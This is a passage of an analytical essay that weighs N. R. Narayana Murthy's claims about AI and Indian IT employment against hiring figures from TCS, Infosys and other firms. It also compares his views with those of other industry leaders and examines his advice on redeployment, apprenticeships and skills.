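Longer hours and better tools both raise output, so the two arguments support each other if the goal is a larger economy. They fit less well with his assurance about jobs. If engineers worked 70 hours a week instead of 40 and produced 24% more per hour, each would deliver about 2.2 times as much, and their employer would need about 2.2 times as much work to keep them all.

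## Indian IT hiring and his advice to firms and workers

In his June 2025 interview with Moneycontrol, Murthy also said AI "will only enhance the growth rate of our industry". The Mainstream quotes him as adding that technology will "create a different kind of job". Readers can check the growth forecast against company accounts. For it to be right, the industry must grow faster than it did before AI, so if it grew 4% a year then, continuing to grow at 4% would not be enough.

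### Growth and headcount since the forecast

So far the forecast has not come true. *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past* (Sangeetha, 2026) reported that, according to the rating agency Crisil, IT services revenue has grown in low single digits since the financial year ending March 2024. In July 2026 Crisil expected muted growth in revenue and headcount for that financial year and the next. The trade body Nasscom uses a wider count that includes foreign companies' own offices in India. It put revenue for the year to March 2025 at about $283 billion, up about 5%, and the workforce at 5.8 million, up about 2%. That year ended just before Murthy spoke, so its growth rate is roughly the one AI was supposed to improve.

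Perhaps growth would have been even slower without AI, and eighteen months is a short time to judge by. Infosys's chief executive, Salil Parekh, said AI brings in about 5.5% of the company's revenue and is growing rapidly, according to Outlook Business' *Infosys Bucks Layoff Trend Despite AI Disruption Across IT Sector* (2026). If that business had doubled in a year, it would have added nearly three percentage points to the company's growth. For a company growing in low single digits, that would leave little or no growth in the rest of the business.

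TCS and Infosys have treated their staff differently. In July 2025 TCS announced that it would cut about 2% of its workforce, roughly 12,000 people, mostly in middle and senior grades. Its headcount fell from 613,069 at the end of June to 582,163 at the end of December, a drop of about 31,000. Unless TCS dismissed far more people than it announced, most of the decline came from not replacing people who left.

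Parekh said that Infosys had made no layoffs in the past year and expected none. (In early 2025 the company had dismissed more than 300 trainees in Mysore who failed its internal tests, but it regards passing them as a condition of the job.) Its headcount still dipped in the first quarter of 2026. The company has kept hiring freshers, though far fewer than at the peak:

| Year to March | Freshers hired by Infosys |
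|---|---|
| 2021 | about 21,000 |
| 2022 | about 85,000 |
| 2023 | about 50,000 |
| 2024 | about 12,000 |
| 2025 | about 15,000 |
| 2026 | more than 20,000 |
| 2027 (plan) | at least 20,000 |

Jain and Pratiksha reported that thirteen large listed IT companies together lost 599 of their 1.76 million employees in the last quarter of 2025. TCS alone lost 11,151, so the other twelve added more than 10,000. Hiring appeared to weaken later in 2026. Business Today's *IT hiring falls to 28 month low* (2026) describes a slump in technology job openings in June, although demand for AI, cloud and cybersecurity skills held up. In October, CNA's *As AI reshapes entry-level jobs* (2026) reported that India's biggest IT firms were hiring far fewer graduates.

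### AI, weak demand and over-hiring

During the pandemic, clients rushed to move their business online, and Indian firms hired for a boom that didn't last. By Nasscom's count, the industry added about 450,000 people in the year to March 2022, 290,000 the next year and 60,000 the year after. In the year to March 2024, Infosys's fresher hiring fell sharply and its headcount shrank by almost 26,000. Coding tools at the time did little more than complete lines of code, so AI can hardly have caused the drop. The tools have since become far better, and Infosys has hired more freshers each year.

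Comparisons with 2022 therefore exaggerate the effect of AI. Infosys now hires about as many freshers as it did just before the boom, but the company is about a quarter larger, so freshers make up a smaller share of its workforce.

Weak demand is harder to separate from AI, because some of what executives call weak demand may be an effect of AI. Clients in telecoms, retail and parts of manufacturing have held back optional projects, and tariffs and wars have made others cautious. Yet the research firm Gartner, cited in The Week, expects worldwide IT spending to rise 13.5%, from $5.56 trillion in 2025 to $6.32 trillion in 2026. Much of the increase pays for AI infrastructure and software, and a client that spends its budget on AI infrastructure has less left for an outsourced project in Bengaluru.

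AI also lowers prices. Dev Chandrasekhar, a partner at the advisory firm Transcendum, told The Week that chief executives privately admit that the same scope of work now brings in less money than a year ago. He takes the gap between growing order books and slow revenue growth as a sign of "AI deflation". Longer contracts could also explain the gap, since a contract of the same value spread over more years adds as much to the order book but less to each year's revenue.

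Chandrasekhar thinks suppliers are keeping the savings from AI until contracts come up for renewal. If so, their profit margins should be rising. Infosys's operating margin rose from 18.4% to 21% in the first quarter of 2026, but a one-off charge for India's new labour laws had lowered the previous quarter's margin. Its margin has been close to 21% for several years, which suggests that any savings from AI are already being passed on to clients or offset by higher costs.

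Ashok Soota, chairman of the smaller firm Happiest Minds, told the same magazine that he had seen no pricing pressure. He said his company passes its productivity savings on to customers, who respond by ordering more. Murthy's optimism depends on customers responding this way, and the evidence would be more persuasive if the large firms' revenue showed the same effect.

TCS's chief executive, K. Krithivasan, said in July 2025 that AI's productivity gains had not caused the job cuts. He blamed a skills mismatch and said the company could not find suitable work for some people. That is plausible for cuts concentrated among managers and senior staff, although new tools can also create such a mismatch.

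Over-hiring probably explains most of the fall up to 2024, and weak demand probably explains much of the stagnation since. AI seems to account for a growing share. Aditya Jhaver, a director at Crisil, said clients increasingly ask for the same results with fewer people. He does not expect mass recruitment to return even if revenue growth reaches double digits again. If he is right, Murthy's forecast about growth could still come true without many more jobs for freshers.

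### From a forecast to a task

At IIT Bombay in December 2025, Murthy asked Indians to accept that "whenever we use a new technology, some routine job(s) will be lost". According to Business Standard's *Routine jobs will be lost as new tech gains ground*, he said companies would grow and hire provided that employers used the technology to help workers do more and workers acquired the skills to master it.

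The first condition protects jobs less than it seems to, because a tool that helps each engineer do more is assistive in Murthy's sense but also lets the firm finish the same work with fewer engineers. The effect on jobs depends more on how the employer uses the saved time than on how the tool works.

His warnings did not grow steadily stronger after that. The Pioneer's *Narayana Murthy urges young people to focus on reskilling* reported that in February 2026 he told a Delhi University audience AI was a "blessing" that may automate low-level tasks. Nine days later, in the Bengaluru talk that Telecomlive covered, he denied that technology could ever reduce jobs "at the macro level".

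He went further at IIT Gandhinagar on 4 December 2026, when he said that AI was taking over routine coding, testing and documentation. According to Pavithran's *Will AI replace IT jobs?* (2026), which drew on a release from the government's Press Information Bureau and reports in the *Times of India* and *Gujarat Samachar*, Murthy also acknowledged that large-scale graduate hiring may not return in the near future.

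In June 2025, Murthy promised that AI would bring growth. In the lecture, he called it "our task" to turn AI into a job creator, as IANS quotes him, which implies that it won't become one by itself. He suggested where the work might come from: information systems that people once thought impossible, old corporate systems that need preparing for AI, and affordable products in Indian languages for farmers, schools, hospitals and small businesses. The Indian-language products could do a lot of good, but they are unlikely to replace much lost income soon, because exports earn roughly four fifths of the industry's revenue and Indian farmers can't pay as much as American banks do.

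### Where he stands among industry leaders

Nandan Nilekani, the chairman of Infosys, is more confident. In October 2026 he called fears of job losses in IT services "hogwash" and "disaster marketing to suit the interests of large capital", according to Rediff's *Nandan Nilekani On AI's Impact* (2026). He was responding to International Monetary Fund head Kristalina Georgieva, who had compared AI to a slow-moving tsunami. Nilekani argued that clients need firms like Infosys more than ever, because using AI well means redesigning a whole business, which involves governance and managing change as well as code. This is an argument about demand for the firms, which could win all of that work and still employ fewer people. For new jobs, he looked largely to India's small businesses.

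Krithivasan made a similar case in February 2026, in reply to the investor Vinod Khosla's prediction that the Indian outsourcing industry would cease to exist. *TCS CEO & MD K Krithivasan sees no major shrinkage of jobs* (Das, 2026) quotes him as expecting no "significant shrinkage" in software engineering jobs, because clients' systems are too complex for engineers to be replaced by a language model that generates code. His argument is reasonable within limits, but TCS's workforce had just shrunk by 5% in six months.

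S. Gopalakrishnan, who forecast a one- to two-year dip followed by recovery, put the industry's workforce at 5.5 million and guessed that it would reach 6–8 million in five years. Even if employment stays flat instead of dipping for the first two years, reaching 6 million would take growth of about 3% a year in the remaining three. Reaching 8 million would take more than 13% a year, which would be another hiring boom. He expected outsourced office work not to grow and admitted that entry-level jobs were already scarce.

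By December 2026 Murthy's view was closer to Gopalakrishnan's than to Nilekani's. Murthy and Gopalakrishnan both expect a poor job market for freshers followed by new kinds of work, but Murthy gave no date for the recovery, so his prediction is much harder to prove wrong.

Vineet Nayar, the former chief executive of HCL Technologies, doubts IT firms' motive to hire more than he doubts demand. He said in February 2026 that Indian IT firms would be driven by profit, and that anyone who expects them to create employment "must be dreaming", according to IANS's *Indian IT firms to remain focused on profits rather than jobs* (2026). He expects large numbers of start-ups to create the jobs instead. His objection matters for Murthy's advice because most of it would require firms to spend money now.

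### Redeployment and the freshers who pay for it

Murthy said that companies should not dismiss people whose tasks AI has taken over, and that their "first duty" is to find them more valuable work. He wants companies to publish how many people they redeploy each year. He also wants them to keep recruiting freshers, redesign apprenticeships, pay apprentices, and let them work with AI tools under experienced mentors. An industry that stops hiring the young, he warned, "will have no architects ten years from now". (An architect in this sense designs the overall structure of a software system.)

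Publishing a redeployment figure would take little effort and might embarrass some firms into doing better. But readers would also need to know how many workers' tasks had disappeared, because a company that reports 6,000 redeployed workers may have had 7,000 in that position, or 20,000. They would also need to know how many of the redeployed workers were still employed a year later and whether their pay had fallen.

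A larger difficulty is that redeployed workers and freshers compete for the same openings. A hypothetical firm with 100,000 employees, of whom 13,000 leave in a normal year, has 13,000 vacancies if the amount of work stays the same. If AI lets the firm do that work with 90,000 people, it can keep the 87,000 who stay and hire 3,000 more. If work also grows by 5%, it can hire 7,500.

A firm can thus follow Murthy's advice on redeployment, lay no one off, and still cut its intake by more than three quarters. Gopalakrishnan's forecast relies on the same arithmetic. The loss falls on graduates who never get an offer, and layoff counts don't include them.

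### Why a firm may not train the architects it needs

Murthy's warning about architects concerns the whole industry, but each firm decides its own hiring. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fresher's first two years cost a firm $10,000 in teaching, pay and mentors' time. The fresher's routine work earns the firm $8,000 in that period, so the net cost is $2,000. A trained engineer who stays is later worth $15,000 to the firm, but half of them leave for competitors, so the expected benefit is $7,500. Because this is well above the net cost, the firm hires.

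Once AI takes over the routine work, the fresher earns the firm nothing while learning, so the net cost rises to $10,000 and the firm does better to stop hiring. The training is still worth more than it costs if you count the value that goes to rivals and to the engineers themselves when they leave. But if every firm stops hiring freshers and plans to recruit trained engineers from the others, the industry runs out of trained engineers.

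Economists since Gary Becker in the 1960s have pointed out that workers can pay for such training by accepting low wages while they learn. India's freshers arguably do so already. Murthy complained in 2017 that their pay had not risen in seven years, which leaves little room to cut it further. Appealing to the industry's long-term interest does not change a firm's costs or returns from training them. Paid apprenticeships could help if they cost less than a full salary, or if several firms or the government shared the cost.

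The ten-year horizon further weakens a firm's incentive to train architects. AI is improving so fast that nobody can be sure clients will still need human architects in the mid-2030s. Training some anyway is a sensible precaution for the industry, but it is easier for a single firm to leave the training to others.

Ravi Kumar, chief executive of Cognizant, an American company that does much of its work in India, told Fortune that it was hiring more graduates than ever because AI tools let them perform above their level. Studies in which less experienced programmers gained the most from AI support this claim. Kumar expects the staffing pyramid to become broader and shorter, with a faster route to expertise. Cognizant also plans to cut about 4,000 jobs, or 1% of its staff, according to Outlook Business. It could do both if lower-paid juniors with good tools replace mid-level staff.

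Analysts who spoke to The Week mostly expect the opposite shape, with AI shrinking the base and raising demand for mid-level specialists. But Ashutosh Sharma of the research firm Forrester said that engineering teams still value juniors, and he expects a pentagon with a flat base instead of a diamond that narrows to a point. If Kumar is right, firms will hire freshers out of self-interest and Murthy's appeal is hardly necessary. The hiring figures from October 2026 suggest that most large firms don't yet agree with Kumar.

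### Learnability and the advice to workers

Murthy advised students to strengthen their mathematics, statistics and logic, to communicate clearly, and to become expert in at least one field where clients use software, such as banking or medicine. He also advised them to learn to use AI tools and verify their output.

Most of this advice follows from "learnability", which he has wanted in recruits for decades. He defines it as the ability to draw general conclusions from specific cases and apply them to new, unstructured situations. Infosys used to test applicants with logic puzzles and hired engineers from every branch, including many who had never programmed. In September 2025, at an anniversary of the company's internship programme, Murthy argued that the ability to learn matters more than changes in technology, according to Storyboard18's *Infosys' NR Narayana Murthy highlights human skills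 AI cannot replace* (2025). He recommended learnability again at Delhi University.

Murthy's advice on what to study seems sound. In The Week, Biswajit Maity of Gartner recommended more specific skills to freshers, including Python and prompt engineering, and NITI Aayog lists prompt engineers among the most common new roles. Statistics will probably stay useful longer than any technique for prompting this year's models. The advice to learn a domain has the best evidence, since Anthropic's analysis of coding sessions found that knowing the problem mattered more than working in a software job.

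Hiring for learnability worked because Infosys then trained its recruits for months at its own expense. A bright graduate without a job has to find that training elsewhere, and NITI Aayog lists gaps in computer science education among India's weaknesses. Murthy asked colleges to update their courses regularly, which would help, but a course doesn't provide years of practice on clients' systems.

The same problem is more acute for verification. Free Press Journal's *AI Impact On IT Jobs* (2026) reported that at the 2026 Bengaluru Tech Summit, Gopalakrishnan also urged engineers to learn to review, debug and certify AI-written code, which can contain errors and security flaws. Reviewing now takes up much of the time saved on coding, so people who do it well should be in demand for as long as AI can't do it reliably. But engineers have usually learned to spot a bad program by writing, testing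 and repairing many small ones, and AI is taking these tasks from freshers. Murthy's mentored apprenticeships are a sensible replacement if firms pay senior engineers to teach.
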